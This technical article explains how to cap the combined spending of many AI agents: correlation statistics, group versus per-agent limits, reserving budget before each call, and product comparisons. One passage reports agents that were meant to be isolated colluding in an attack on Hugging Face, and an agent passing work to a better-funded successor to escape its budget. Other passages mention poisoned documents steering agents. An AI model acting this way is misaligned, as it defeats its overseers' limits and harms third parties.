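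However, agents that share a workload probably don't vary independently. A batch of long documents raises spending for all of them that day. Suppose the spending of any two agents has a correlation of 0.1, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means they rise and fall exactly together. Pairing each of the 21 agents with each of the other 20 gives 420 pairings, and each adds 0.1 to the variance of the total. The variance is then 21 + 42 = 63, and the standard deviation is √63, or $7.94. The same rise of $16.80 is only 2.12 standard deviations, and a total that high would occur by chance about six times a year.

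In general, if each of n agents is z standard deviations above normal and every pair has correlation ρ, then:

Group's distance above normal = z × √n / √(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If each agent's consumption rises by 0.8 standard deviations and the correlation between agents is 0.1, the group's total rises by at most 2.53 of its own standard deviations, however large the group is. In the invented group, a correlation of only 0.025 reduces the total's rise to about three standard deviations. An owner who assumes the agents are independent without checking will greatly overestimate how well the alarm detects such a rise.

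The calculation so far treats every agent as spending exactly $2.80. More realistically, each agent's average would rise to $2.80, and its daily spending would still vary around it. On roughly a quarter of days, at least one agent would then pass the three-standard-deviation threshold and set off an alarm, and the owner would look for a fault in one agent when the cause affected all 21. An alarm on the total, also set at three standard deviations, would go off on about 75% of days if the agents' spending varied independently, but on only 19% if the correlation between agents were 0.1.

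A hard group limit of $60 wouldn't stop this rise either, because $58.80 is below it. But the limit doesn't depend on the correlation. If the agents' costs rise further, the limit stops the group at $60, whether or not a statistical test flags the day as unusual.

### Why sensible individual limits add up badly

A careful owner might base each limit on past spending instead of a round number like $5. A common choice would be the 99th percentile, the amount an agent's spending stays below on 99 days out of 100. If daily spending follows a bell curve, this is 2.33 standard deviations above the average, or $4.33 for each agent in the invented group. The 21 limits add up to about $91.

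The group's own 99th percentile is much lower, at about $53 ($42 + 2.33 × $4.58) if the agents spend independently. Adding up the individual percentiles gives $91, which is $38 more, because it allows for all 21 agents having their worst day in a hundred on the same day. A correlation of 0.1 raises the group's figure to about $60, and it would reach $91 only if the correlation were 1.

Limits of $4.33 would also interrupt legitimate work. The chance that at least one of 21 independent agents reaches its limit on a normal day is 1 − 0.99²¹, or 19%. The owner would have to deal with a needlessly stopped agent on about one day in five, and the group could still spend $31 more than the budget. Higher limits would cause fewer interruptions but allow even more spending.

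Real costs are unlikely to follow a bell curve exactly. In the invented example, the curve gives agents negative costs on about 2% of days. Long runs and retries also make very expensive days more common than the curve predicts, so an owner should calculate the percentiles from actual records. The gap between the two figures will usually remain, because agents rarely all have their most expensive day on the same date.

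### Dividing the budget equally

Individual limits can cap the group's total if they add up to the budget. If each of the 21 agents gets an equal share of $60, or about $2.86, the group can't exceed $60 as long as its membership is fixed and each limit holds.

Equal shares also need no shared record, so an agent can check its own limit even if it loses contact with the others. Simultaneous calls by different agents can't all pass the same check and spend the same money. A runaway agent can't use up the other agents' shares. For a fixed set of agents with similar, predictable work, equal shares may be all the owner needs.

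The main drawback is that one agent can't use what another leaves unspent. Suppose ten agents in the invented group need $4 each and the other eleven need $1 each. The day's work would cost $51, which is within the budget. With equal shares, the ten busy agents each stop at $2.86, together leaving more than $11 of work undone, while the other eleven leave over $20 of the budget unspent.

This would happen to some extent every day. On a normal day, about four of the 21 agents would need more than $2.86, so their document reviews would stop partway through while the group still had plenty of money left. Finishing them would cost only a little over $2 in total.

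Small shares also leave money unusable if the software starts a call only when the remaining budget covers the call's maximum cost. A call in the invented group can cost up to $0.40, so an agent with $0.39 left has to stop. Across 21 separate shares, this could leave more than $8 unusable, compared with less than $0.40 in one shared budget.

Khan tested an extreme case with three agents and a budget of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. The software set aside 31 units for a call, although the call cost 23. Equal shares of 20 units were too small for any agent to start. When the agents drew on a shared budget that let only one reserve money at a time, one agent could run. Raising the budget to 100 units gave each agent a share of 33, and all three ran. Khan repeated each version 30 times with the same result, but the model settings left almost nothing to chance, so these runs demonstrate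 the arithmetic and are not 30 independent pieces of evidence.

Equal shares also fail when the group grows. If a 22nd agent gets the same $2.86, the permitted total rises to $62.86. Reducing each share to $2.73 ($60 / 22) doesn't fully solve this, because agents that have already spent $2.86 can't return the difference. To divide the remaining money correctly, the owner has to know how much the whole group has spent, which requires the shared record that equal shares were supposed to avoid. If the 341 agents in the spawning example split $60 equally, each would get less than $0.18, too little to guarantee one call.

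Some companies adjust the shares or pool them. In Digiday's *The case for and against AI token capping*, the marketing agency Roast gives each employee a set amount of tokens but can raise individual caps at busy times. Another agency, Dept, caps teams rather than individuals. A team cap lets a busy person use what a colleague doesn't need without asking anyone to reallocate tokens. Roast's method keeps more control over each person's use, but someone has to notice who needs more and approve the increase. That is manageable for staff but much harder for agents that may need a decision within seconds, at any hour.

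### What limits on one agent still do well

Per-agent limits are still useful because they are much better than a group total at finding one faulty agent. If a single worker spends $5 instead of $2, it is three standard deviations above its own average. The same $3 raises the group's total by only about two-thirds of a standard deviation, which is too little to notice.

A per-agent limit also stops a stuck worker before it harms the others. A worker caught in a retry loop at $12 an hour reaches its $5 limit in 25 minutes, and the other 20 can carry on. If the only limit were $60 for the whole group, the stuck worker could spend $20 while the others spent their normal $40, and then all 21 would stop. The owner should keep the $5 limits and add the group limit above them. The $5 limits no longer have to add up to $60, because their purpose is to contain individual faults.

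A Forcepoint simulation, reported by SC Media, shows how effective limits on a single agent can be. A research agent read a poisoned source that kept suggesting more subtopics to investigate. Without limits on calls or recursion, the agent made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10. With a call budget, a depth limit and a circuit breaker, it stopped after one call, at a simulated cost of $0.02. Forcepoint chose the price per call and the 500-call maximum for the demonstration, so the simulation doesn't measure how much such limits would save in practice.

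Individual limits can also prompt someone to investigate before the whole budget is at risk. The media agency PMG has a daily AI limit of $50 per person, according to Digiday. Employees who reach it more than once may get a larger budget or advice on using a different model, depending on what they need. An owner can treat agents similarly. A worker that keeps reaching its $5 limit may be stuck in a loop or may have the longest documents, and the owner should be able to tell which from its record of calls.

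## Deciding which agents form a group and what to count

The owner has to decide which agents belong to a group before software can add up the group's consumption. The owner may group agents because one party pays for them, they work on the same task, or they use the same scarce capacity. These reasons often give different groups, and one agent can belong to several.

### Three questions that draw the boundary

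For each agent, the owner can ask who pays for its calls, which task started it, and whose work slows down or stops if it uses too much.

Suppose the owner's department in the invented firm also pays about $5 a night for an indexing agent that files finished documents. Another department runs and pays for a translation agent, and the customer-service team has six agents of its own. All the agents use one account with the model provider and share its limit on tokens per minute. Today the coordinator is using eight of its 20 workers to review a set of leases, and it has asked the translation agent for help.

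| What the agents share | Members | Number | Limit that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payer | Coordinator, 20 workers, indexing agent | 22 | Dollars per day |
| Task (the lease review) | Coordinator, eight workers, translation agent | 10 | Dollars per task |
| Capacity (the provider account) | All of these agents, the other workers and customer service | 29 | Tokens per minute |

The coordinator belongs to all three groups. The indexing agent doesn't work on the leases, but its $5 comes out of the same $60, so a normal day costs $47 and leaves only $13. Another department pays for the translation agent's work on the leases, so the lease review could run up a large translation bill while the owner's total looked normal.

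The right group depends on the harm the owner wants to prevent. For a budget, the owner should start with the payer's group, because its total has to stay under $60. A limit per task then stops one job from using up the day's money, and a limit on the account protects other users. Putting all 29 agents under one spending limit would be a mistake, because a fault in the document review could shut down customer service. In the example, the owner gets separate funding for the indexing agent, so the group with the $60 limit is again the coordinator and its 20 workers.

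When an agent belongs to several groups, each of its calls should count toward every group's total, and the software should refuse the call if any of those groups has reached its limit. *Cortex Agents shared resource budgets*, from the cloud data company Snowflake, describes such an overlap. An agent has a monthly limit of 1,000 credits (Snowflake's billing unit) across all users, and the finance team has a limit of 500. Finance loses access if it reaches 500 first, while the other teams can continue. If all users together reach 1,000 first, everyone loses access, including finance, even if it has credits left in its own budget.

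Some products don't enforce every limit that seems to apply. LiteLLM is a gateway, a component outside the agents that their calls pass through. According to LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits*, spending on a key that belongs to a team counts only against the budgets of the team and its members, not the key owner's personal budget. Version 1.94.0 enforced the personal budget as well, but version 1.95.0 removed that. An owner who sets both budgets could easily rely on the personal one without realizing that it doesn't limit the team key.

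### How new agents stay in the group

A list of 21 agents is out of date as soon as the coordinator starts another one. The system that enforces the limit therefore has to put each new agent in its parent's group automatically. If agents declare their own group, a bug or a malicious document can lead one to declare the wrong group or none.

LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* describes a spending cap for each session that relies on such a declaration. The caller puts a session label in a header on each call. LiteLLM can refuse calls without a label, but the documented design includes no check that the label is correct, so an agent that sends a new label gets a new allowance.

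*L3M* (2026) is a design for software that runs agents. An agent must ask the software to create a child. The software names the child under its parent, much as a file's path includes the name of its folder, so it can find a whole family by looking up every name that begins with the parent's. It also lends the child part of the parent's allowance and rejects any loan larger than what the parent has left.

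Once the software has a record of each agent's ancestors, it can count the agent's spending toward their totals too, as *Agent libOS* does. Suppose worker 7 in the invented group starts a helper, and the helper makes a call that costs $0.10. The software adds $0.10 to three totals: the helper's, worker 7's, and the total for the coordinator and all its descendants. Worker 7's $5 limit therefore covers the helper's spending too. If the coordinator and its descendants have spent $59.80 and the helper's next call could cost $0.40, the software refuses the call because it could exceed the group's limit, even if the helper has spent very little.

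The three totals overlap, so adding them would count the same $0.10 three times. Only the top total shows what the group has spent. *AESP* (2026), a protocol for agents that make payments, applies the same rule directly to money. It debits each sub-agent's spending from its parent's budget as well as its own, and a person must approve every new sub-agent.

A group can overspend if each child inherits its parent's total only once, at the start. In *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026), infrastructure outside the agents tracks their budgets and counts what a parent has already consumed against each new child's budget. The paper proves that a child never has more left than its parent, but the proof covers only a single line of descent. Suppose the coordinator has spent $10 of $60 and starts two workers. Each has $50 left, so together they could spend $100 unless one worker's spending also reduces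 what the other may spend. A shared session total would do this, as would charging each worker's spending to its ancestors.

A dollar ceiling inside a credential has the same weakness. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of AIP, an identity protocol for agents, whose credentials carry a spending ceiling but no running balance. If each of the 20 workers held a credential with a $60 ceiling, together they could spend $1,200 without exceeding any ceiling.

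Agents can also have more than one parent, for example when two workers send their results to the same reviewer. Zhu and Wang point out that the reviewer does not own the sum of both workers' budgets, because both may have passed on a claim to the same money. Both workers descend from the coordinator, so software that follows each line of descent separately would charge the coordinator's family $0.20 for a $0.10 call by the reviewer. The software should collect all the reviewer's ancestors first and charge each of them once.

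Copying agents raises the same problem. *Agent libOS* can start a new agent from the saved state of an old one, and it reserves the copy's budget from what the current parent has left. Otherwise, restoring an agent that was saved with $5 could bring back money the group has since spent.

Even a simple split between parent and child can create money if the software doesn't check the amounts. In *Concordat* (2026), a system for running agents, a parent that hands work to a child also transfers part of its allowance. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, so a parent could transfer minus $5 and end up with $5 more. Version 0.0.4 fixed this.

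None of these methods finds agents that cooperate without a common parent. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged messages in July 2026, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) adds that one agent handed its work to a successor with more computing budget as its own ran low.

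An owner can't list a group that nobody knows about, so the best protection is an outer limit on everything one party pays for, or on all the capacity of one set of machines. This limit covers every agent using that party's money or those machines, even if nobody knows which agents are working together.

### What current products can group

Docker, whose software runs programs in isolated containers, offers agent budgets that apply mainly to a task, as its *Budget* explains, and so does TokenOps, a cost-control system from Microsoft. Snowflake's budgets are closer to grouping agents by who pays. *Resource budgets for Cortex Agents* covers Snowflake's limits on an agent, whoever uses it, while Snowflake's team budgets apply to the users.

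| Budget | What it adds together | Period | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker, run-wide | All agents in a session | The session | Other sessions, and agents in external programs |
| Docker, named | Agents that list the same budget name | The session | Agents that don't list the name, as well as the run-wide budget's gaps |
| Snowflake, agent | Use of agents with the same tag | A month | Requests that start in CoWork, Snowflake's assistant |
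| Snowflake, team | Use of shared agents by users with the same tag | A month | Users whom nobody has tagged |
| Microsoft, TokenOps | Calls with the same run identifier | One run | Calls that bypass its software, and costs other than tokens |

Docker's run-wide budget could hold the 21 invented agents to a shared $60 with one setting. Agents that list the same named budget also share its limit, so adding an agent to it doesn't add money. An agent can list several budgets, and the first to run out stops the run. However, the $60 limit would apply to each session, not each day. A session can last longer than a day, and a second session on the same day gets another $60. Docker keeps the totals in memory, so a restart resets them to zero even when the agents resume an old conversation.

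Snowflake's agent and team budgets have only monthly periods, so the hypothetical owner's closest option to $60 a day is $1,800 for a 30-day month. At full pace the 21 agents spend $252 an hour, so they could use up the month's money in about seven hours, and Snowflake's standard budgets may take up to another eight hours to act. Snowflake does offer daily limits, but according to its *Per-user quotas*, these apply to each user separately, so the owner can't use them to limit the group's total daily spending.

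Snowflake attributes the cost of a request to the place where the request started. If half of an agent's requests come through CoWork, a budget on the agent alone doesn't include their cost. This gap is easy to miss because the agent does the same work either way. An administrator must also tag each team member individually, and a tag change can take up to eight hours to reach the budget.

TokenOps attaches the same run identifier to every call in a task, even when the task moves between programs or services. It can also set budgets by type of agent or segment of users, which an owner needs if one person can start many runs. Microsoft found that a shared identifier wasn't enough on its own. In an early test, two agents had the same run identifier but separate spending counters, so a $2 cap allowed each agent to spend $2 instead of limiting their combined spending.

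Microsoft's comparison with four other tools makes TokenOps look more unusual than it is. The comparison lists LiteLLM's budgets as covering projects and users, but LiteLLM also documents a session cap, which can do much the same job if callers use the right label. The session counters expire after an hour by default, so an owner who wants a daily total would also have to change that setting.

### Choosing the units

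The budget is in dollars, so the group's main limit should be too. Tracking other units can reveal faults that don't show up in spending, or reveal them sooner.

| Unit | What it reveals | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Overspending across models and providers | Crowding out of other users, and models without a listed price |
| Tokens | Growing context and very long answers | Differences in price between models and between input and output |
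| Calls | Retry loops | The size and cost of each call |
| Simultaneous agents | Fan-out | One agent that never stops, or a long series of replacements |
| Processor time | Programs that keep running without calling a model | Time spent waiting, and work on other companies' machines |

In the earlier example with a growing context, a worker's normal day takes 400,000 input tokens and 40,000 output tokens and costs $2. A limit of 440,000 tokens would allow that day's work, but it would also allow a day in which almost all of the 440,000 tokens were output, which would cost nearly $9.

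Calls are also a poor substitute for money. A limit of 600 calls a day holds the invented group's spending to $60 at the usual price, but to $240 if every call costs the maximum of $0.40. A limit of 21 simultaneous agents doesn't stop a coordinator from replacing failed workers one at a time, so hundreds of agents could run in a day without more than 21 running at once.

Counting simultaneous agents as well as money is still useful. If the group doubled in size, it could spend its $60 in seven minutes instead of 14. A sudden rise in the number of agents gives the owner a warning before most of the money has gone.

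The same unit can mean different things in different products. Docker counts tokens read from the provider's cache towards its token limit, although they usually cost less than new input. Its time limit applies to the sum of the agents' working time, so a session doesn't reach the limit while its user is reading or at lunch. If Docker adds up the time of agents that work in parallel, 21 busy agents would use up a ten-minute limit in about half a minute.

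Limits on different resources should stay separate. Zhu and Wang treat a budget as a list of amounts in different units and forbid unauthorised exchanges between them. A group then can't use unspent dollars to run extra agents that would crowd out other users.

### What the meter misses

A dollar limit works only if the meter records all the spending. Many models generate a long passage of reasoning before the answer, and providers usually charge for it as output even if the user never sees it. If a model writes 10,000 hidden tokens and a 500-token visible answer, the output costs $0.21 at the invented price, but a meter that counts only the visible answer records $0.01. Microsoft cites research in which reasoning models used about 20 times as many tokens as a plain model on a trivial question, with no gain in accuracy. The meter should use the provider's usage record instead of counting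 tokens in the answer.

Programs often receive an answer piece by piece, as a stream, and the provider typically sends the token count at the end. If the call ends early, such as when the program cancels the stream, the count may never arrive, although the provider may still charge for the output so far. Safeguards can make such cancellations more common. For example, TokenOps cancels an answer that has begun to repeat itself and then tries again, so the meter has to include both attempts.

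A single entry in the records can also include retries. *Agent libOS* counts one call even if its software sends the request several times, and its counters don't measure money or the provider's bill. An owner who wanted to apply its method to a dollar budget would have to add prices and check the result against the bill.

A dollar limit can fail to cap spending when model prices are missing. If Docker has no price for a model, that model's calls add nothing to the dollar total, though Docker shows a warning and lets the owner enter a price. *Concordat* counts tokens and tool calls but has no model prices, so the application has to deduct the dollars. If the developer leaves out that code, the agents can spend any amount without using up their dollar allowance.

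Calls that agents make for their own upkeep, such as condensing a long conversation, also cost money. Docker counts the condensing calls, and owners should check whether other products do too.

Other costs don't come from model calls. Microsoft's formula for the cost of a run includes only tokens and their prices. If a worker also makes 1,000 paid searches at a hypothetical $0.01 each, the formula leaves out $10. Counting tool calls would reveal the searches, but not their cost unless the owner supplied a price for each tool.

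Cloud machines that agents start can leave an even larger gap, because they may keep costing money after the agent has finished. Suppose a worker rents a machine at $2 an hour for a ten-minute job on Friday evening and nobody turns it off. By Monday morning, 60 hours later, it has cost $120, twice the group's daily budget, without using any tokens. Computing costs may also be recorded late. Snowflake counts AI use towards its per-user quotas within minutes, but may not count the computing behind a database query until several hours after the query ends. It also can't combine the two in one quota, because it measures them in different kinds of credit.

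The owner can find many of these gaps by comparing the meter's total for a day with all of that day's charges, including those from tool vendors and cloud companies. If the meter shows $42 and the charges come to $50, the meter is missing 16% of the cost, so a $60 limit would allow about $71 of actual spending.

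## Keeping one running total for many agents

Even a complete meter does little to limit a group's spending if each agent keeps its own. The early fault in TokenOps let two agents with separate counters each spend up to a $2 cap. Microsoft fixed this by moving the counter out of the agents' programs into one shared record that both read and write. When the second agent starts, the remaining budget already reflects what the first has spent. This is enough for agents that take turns, but agents that work at the same time can still overspend, because several may read the total before any has added its own cost.

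### When several agents spend the same money

The invented group has spent $59.60 of its $60. Before each call, an agent's program reads the total. The remaining $0.40 covers even the most expensive call, so if all 21 programs read the total within the same few seconds, they all start a call. The 21 calls cost $2.10 at the usual price and $8.40 at the highest, so the group's total ends up between $61.70 and $68, even though every program read the correct total and followed its rule.

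Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which step happens first. Here the risk lasts from the check until the program records the cost, which is the whole length of a model call. A call can take many seconds, so with 21 busy agents, some calls will almost certainly overlap.

Khan's test with three agents and a budget of 60 units, which earlier showed the limits of equal shares, also reproduced this race. Each agent's call to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, used 23 units, so the budget covered only two calls. In the version without protection, each agent checked the budget before its call and recorded its usage afterwards. In all 30 trials, the three agents passed the check while the total was still zero and together used 69 units.

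The three agents ran inside a single program that did only one thing at a time. While the first agent waited for the model's reply, the program moved on to the second, which checked the budget before the first had recorded anything. Keeping all the agents in one program is therefore not enough to prevent the race.

The protected versions all stayed within the budget, whether the agents had equal shares or a lock let only one of them reserve money at a time.

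| Version | Budget | Agents that could run | Units spent | Trials over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget, no lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared budget, locked reservation of 31 | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Equal shares of 20 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Equal shares of 33 | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

With the lock, only one agent could run, because two reservations of 31 units come to 62, which is over the budget. Two calls would actually have cost only 46. If a refused agent had waited for the first call to finish, 37 units would have been left, enough for a second reservation but not a third. When the only obstacle is money set aside for calls in flight, software should let a call wait briefly before refusing it, because refusing it outright prevents work that the group can afford.

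Khan also varied the budget in the unprotected version. The agents overspent only when three calls together exceeded the budget, so at 69 or 100 units the faulty code gave the same result as correct code. The owner in the invented example would also have trouble noticing the fault, because the race does no harm on a normal $42 day and first shows up when spending reaches the limit.

### Reserving the money before the call

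The cure is to record the cost before the call starts. Nobody knows the actual cost at that point, so the software records the most that the call could cost and corrects the figure later. For each call, it does the following:

1. **Estimate.** Calculate the maximum cost from the input and the limit on output.
2. **Reserve.** Add up the settled costs, the reservations for calls in flight and the new estimate. If the sum is within the hard limit, record the new reservation. Otherwise, refuse the call or make it wait. The check and the recording must be a single operation that no other agent can interrupt.
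3. **Call.** Send the request to the provider, with the same output limit that went into the estimate.
4. **Settle.** When the call ends, replace the reservation with the actual cost from the provider's usage record.
5. **Release.** Make the difference available to the whole group.
6. **Keep the reservation if the outcome is unknown.** Hold the full amount until the provider's records show what the call cost.

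When the total is $59.60, the 21 programs now request $0.40 each. The software grants one request, which brings the total to $60, and the other 20 programs have to wait. If the call costs the usual $0.10, the software releases the remaining $0.30. Another reservation needs $0.40, so the group stops at $59.70.

Engineers call the operation in step 2 atomic. Many databases can do it with one command that adds an amount only if the result stays within a limit. If the software reads the total with one command and writes the reservation with another, the race can occur again, although the gap between reading and writing is now much shorter. Microsoft's published sample code for TokenOps first checks the budget and then enters the call in the shared record. Anyone who builds on that code needs to know whether the record repeats the check when it accepts the entry.

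Speed is the usual argument for a weaker check. By default, TokenOps reads a local copy of the total before each call and updates the shared record just afterwards. This avoids a network trip, but the local copies can be out of date, so two agents can spend the same money. TokenOps also has a strict mode that reads the shared record every time. Strict mode is worth the delay for a hard limit, especially in a group like the invented one, where even a busy agent starts a call only every 30 seconds.

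Step 6 matters when a connection breaks after the request has gone out. The provider may have completed the call and charged for it, or may never have received the request. Releasing the reservation could therefore leave the running total too low, while resending the request could make the owner pay twice. *Agent libOS* records each planned outside action before sending anything. If the system crashes before the result arrives, it leaves the action marked as unknown and does not repeat it automatically, though it can look up a receipt where the provider offers one.

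Khan's library applies a stricter rule to money and never returns the amount reserved for a failed call. In the hypothetical group, ten lost calls a day would take $4 out of the budget, though they probably cost $1 or less. The owner could return the difference to the budget after comparing the running total with the provider's bill.

### What the guarantee depends on

If call *i* costs *cᵢ*, the software counts *rᵢ* for it, and the budget is *B*, the method is meant to guarantee that:

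Σ*cᵢ* ≤ Σ*rᵢ* ≤ *B*

In words, actual costs never exceed reservations, and reservations never exceed the budget. (After a call settles, *rᵢ* is its recorded cost.) Reservations stay within the budget because the software refuses any that would take the total above *B*. Actual costs stay within reservations only if every reservation covers its call, which depends on the provider as well as on the owner's software.

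The estimate of input tokens has to be at least the number the provider bills. Khan used the input's byte count as the estimate, because a token normally takes up at least one byte. This worked for OpenAI's models and for models hosted by Groq. For Anthropic's models, the estimate had to be doubled, because a provider can add text after the customer sends the request, such as longer descriptions of the agent's tools. In the worst case that Khan observed, the provider billed 1.88 times as many tokens as the byte count, so doubling left only a small margin.

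Prices also have to stay the same between the reservation and the bill, and the provider has to respect the limit on output. The second condition can fail with reasoning models. According to Khan, their providers bill for hidden tokens that the ordinary output limit doesn't cover, which can amount to 5 to 50 times the visible output.

For example, a call with 20,000 input tokens and a limit of 17,000 output tokens can cost at most $0.40 at the invented prices. If the model can also produce 10,000 hidden tokens outside that limit, the maximum is $0.60. With 21 such calls running at once, the software would have reserved $8.40 for calls that could cost $12.60. The owner should check whether the provider's limit counts hidden reasoning. If it doesn't, the owner can use a separate setting that many providers offer to cap reasoning, and the software can add that cap to each reservation. A cap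 of 1,024 reasoning tokens at $15 per million adds about a cent and a half.

The remaining assumption is that the provider reports usage correctly. Khan found four reports of missing or wrong usage data in one agent framework, then simulated the effect in sets of 1,000 sessions. With correct usage data, no session exceeded its budget. When the data showed half the true cost, 666 sessions did, and the average overspend was 13.9% of the budget. When it showed a fifth of the true cost, every session overspent, by 138% on average. In that case, comparing the running total with the true bill after every three calls cut the number of sessions that overspent to 593 and the average overspend to 22.9%.

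An owner who doesn't trust the reports could skip step 5 and never release anything, so a report that was too low would do no harm. But with every call counted at $0.40, the example group would reach its $60 limit after 150 calls, which would usually cost $15 in total.

### How late checks and step limits compare

Many agent frameworks count steps, or check the cost only after each call. Khan compared five such controls with Khan's own library, which reserves part of the budget before each call. The test used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, a budget of two cents, and a task that made the agent retry repeatedly. Each control had 30 runs. The five controls overspent in every run, while Khan's library never overspent.

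A second comparison used three cheaper models and a budget of about half a cent. The table shows average spending as a percentage of the budget.

| Control | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, limit of 20 steps | 118% | 881% | 606% |
| CrewAI, limit of 5 iterations | 80% | 1,395% | No completed runs |
| AutoGen, limit of 4 turns | 32% | 908% | 172% |
| LangGraph, cost check after each call | 116% | 168% | 113% |
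| LiteLLM gateway, cost check after each call | 105% | 168% | 113% |
| Khan's library, reservation before each call | 12% | 0% | 34% |

The step limits gave very different results because a step costs much more with some models than with others. AutoGen's limit of four turns held spending to a third of the budget with one model but let it reach nine times the budget with another. The cost checks worked much better because they stopped the agent as soon as the total crossed the budget, which limited the overspend to a single call. The cost of that call is a large percentage of a half-cent budget but a trivial percentage of a $60 one. However, these tests had only one agent, and 21 agents can each have a call in progress when the total crosses the limit.

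The 0% for Claude Haiku in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because the agent did nothing. The library refused its first call, since the reservation alone was larger than the budget. Larger budgets make a fairer test. With two cents and the same model, the library allowed one call and refused the next. In 160 further runs, with settings that made the model's output vary, Khan found no overspending and no mistaken refusals. These runs are better evidence than the 30 repetitions, which were nearly identical.

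Reserving first doesn't help if the estimate is poor. Khan also wrote a simplified version of the library with a cruder estimate, which let spending reach 168% of the budget with Claude Haiku and 153% with Llama. A four-line counter that used the same careful estimate as the library matched the library's results for a single agent. The owner of a group of agents needs the algorithm, a good estimate and a lock, but not this particular library.

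The result for LiteLLM may be out of date. Microsoft's list of references describes LiteLLM's documentation as covering "spend reservation", so newer versions may check earlier than the version Khan compared.

### What over-reserving costs

Safe estimates are usually much too high. Across 5,190 calls, Khan's default method reserved an average of 6.2 times the actual cost, with a median of 2.5 times. An estimate that adjusted to earlier calls lowered the median to 2.1 times. Asking the provider to count the tokens first made the reservation almost exact but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

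A service that runs 1,000 sessions a day at $0.50 each would spend $500 a day but, at the default method's average, reserve about $3,000 over that day. These reservations tie up cash if the customer has to keep prepaid credit to match them, but if the provider bills afterwards, they are only entries in the customer's own record.

In the invented group, 21 calls in flight reserve $8.40 and will probably cost $2.10. Agents may have to wait once settled costs pass $51.60. But each finished call frees about $0.30 that it reserved but didn't spend, and an agent can start another call as long as $0.40 is free. The waits slow the group near the end of its budget, and less than $0.40 goes unused.

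Reservations can leave a significant share of a very small budget unspent. Khan connected the library to Rig, an existing agent framework, and gave it 40 tasks and a budget of five cents. It completed 22 tasks for 4.04 cents and refused the other 18. The completed tasks cost 0.18 cents on average, but reservations were about 5.6 times the actual cost, so a typical reservation was a little over one cent. The remaining 0.96 cents, about a fifth of the budget, could not cover that.

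Reservation also doesn't ensure that agents share the money fairly. In another run, four agents drew on the same five cents and completed 11, 6, 4 and 2 calls, according to Khan's record. The total stayed within the budget, but whoever asked first got the money. An owner who wants every agent to get some of it still needs per-agent limits under the group limit.

### Agent Contracts and the check after each step

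*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) divides the budget among the agents before work begins. The coordinator gives each worker a share, and the shares must not add up to more than the coordinator's own budget. The coordinator typically keeps 10% to 15% in reserve. When a worker finishes, its unused share goes into a common pool to be reallocated.

With a 10% reserve, each of the 21 hypothetical agents would start with $2.57. If ten of them finished after spending $1 each, their unspent money would raise the pool from $6 to $21.70, and the busier agents could draw on it. This solves the main problem with fixed equal shares, which is that some agents run short while others have money left over.

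Enforcement is the weaker part. Ye and Tan point out that software learns how many tokens a call used only when the call returns, so their monitor adds up consumption after each step and halts an agent that has gone over budget. They acknowledge that this can't stop a single call from exceeding the budget, and they class cost ceilings as only approximately enforceable.

In one of Ye and Tan's tests, three agents researched 50 topics in turn, with a budget of 100,000 tokens for each topic. Ye and Tan report no violations of their budget rule, but they counted a violation only if the agents' shares added up to more than the budget, which the software could prevent when it assigned the shares. In one trial, an agent with a share of 40,000 tokens consumed 56,000 before the monitor halted it. Ye and Tan present this as proof that enforcement works, but the monitor stopped the agent only after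 it had exceeded its share by 40%.

In Ye and Tan's programming test, agents with contracts used 90% fewer tokens than agents without. The saving can't be credited to the running total alone, because the agents with contracts were also limited to three attempts, while the others had six, and only those with contracts were reminded of their remaining budget. They also solved fewer of the problems, 52.9% compared with 60.0%, although Ye and Tan found that this difference was not statistically significant.

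Khan says the same software refuses calls in advance, and it stayed within budget in Khan's comparisons. The two accounts probably describe different ways of using it. In one comparison, the component that enforces contracts failed with an error in every trial, so Khan's test code applied the cap itself. Khan also notes that the software prevents parallel agents from overspending only if the developer calls its advance check before every model call.

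### How far a late check overshoots

When software checks only recorded costs, its total is missing two amounts. One is the cost of calls in flight. The other is the cost of calls that have finished but haven't reached the record yet, which is the group's rate of spending multiplied by the reporting delay. When the recorded total reaches the hard limit and the software starts refusing calls, the group still has to pay both:

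Maximum overshoot = calls in flight × maximum cost per call + spending rate × reporting delay

The hypothetical group can have 21 calls in progress at once, each costing up to $0.40, for a total of up to $8.40. At full pace it spends $4.20 a minute, so a ten-minute delay adds $42.

| Reporting delay | Calls in flight | Spending during the delay | Overshoot | Final bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $8.40 | $0 | $8.40 | $68.40 |
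| 1 minute | $8.40 | $4.20 | $12.60 | $72.60 |
| 10 minutes | $8.40 | $42 | $50.40 | $110.40 |
| 1 hour | $8.40 | $252 | $260.40 | $320.40 |
| 8 hours | $8.40 | $2,016 | $2,024.40 | $2,084.40 |

Even a ten-minute delay lets the bill exceed the $105 that the 21 per-agent limits allow in total, so the group limit adds no protection if the per-agent limits work promptly.

The table assumes that calls made during the delay cost the usual $0.10 each. If every call cost $0.40, the group would spend $16.80 a minute, and a ten-minute delay would add $168. An owner who wants a true maximum, for example to decide how far below the budget to set the limit, has to use the highest possible spending rate.

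The owner can reduce the first part of the overshoot by allowing fewer calls at once. Microsoft's TokenOps can queue or reject calls when too many are running, and a limit of five at a time reduces the invented group's $8.40 to $2. Reservation removes both parts for every call that uses it, because the money is added to the total before the call starts. Costs outside the reservation system, such as rented machines, are still added late.

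### Which provider limits stop spending, and when

Microsoft warns that bills lag behind spending and that a monthly cap can't stop runaway spending in time, but it doesn't say how long the lag is. The Snowflake delays mentioned earlier are up to eight hours for standard budgets and minutes for AI use under per-user quotas. At full pace, the hypothetical group would overshoot by about $2,000 with an eight-hour delay and by tens of dollars with a delay of minutes.

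Khan lists several limits that providers enforce on their own side:

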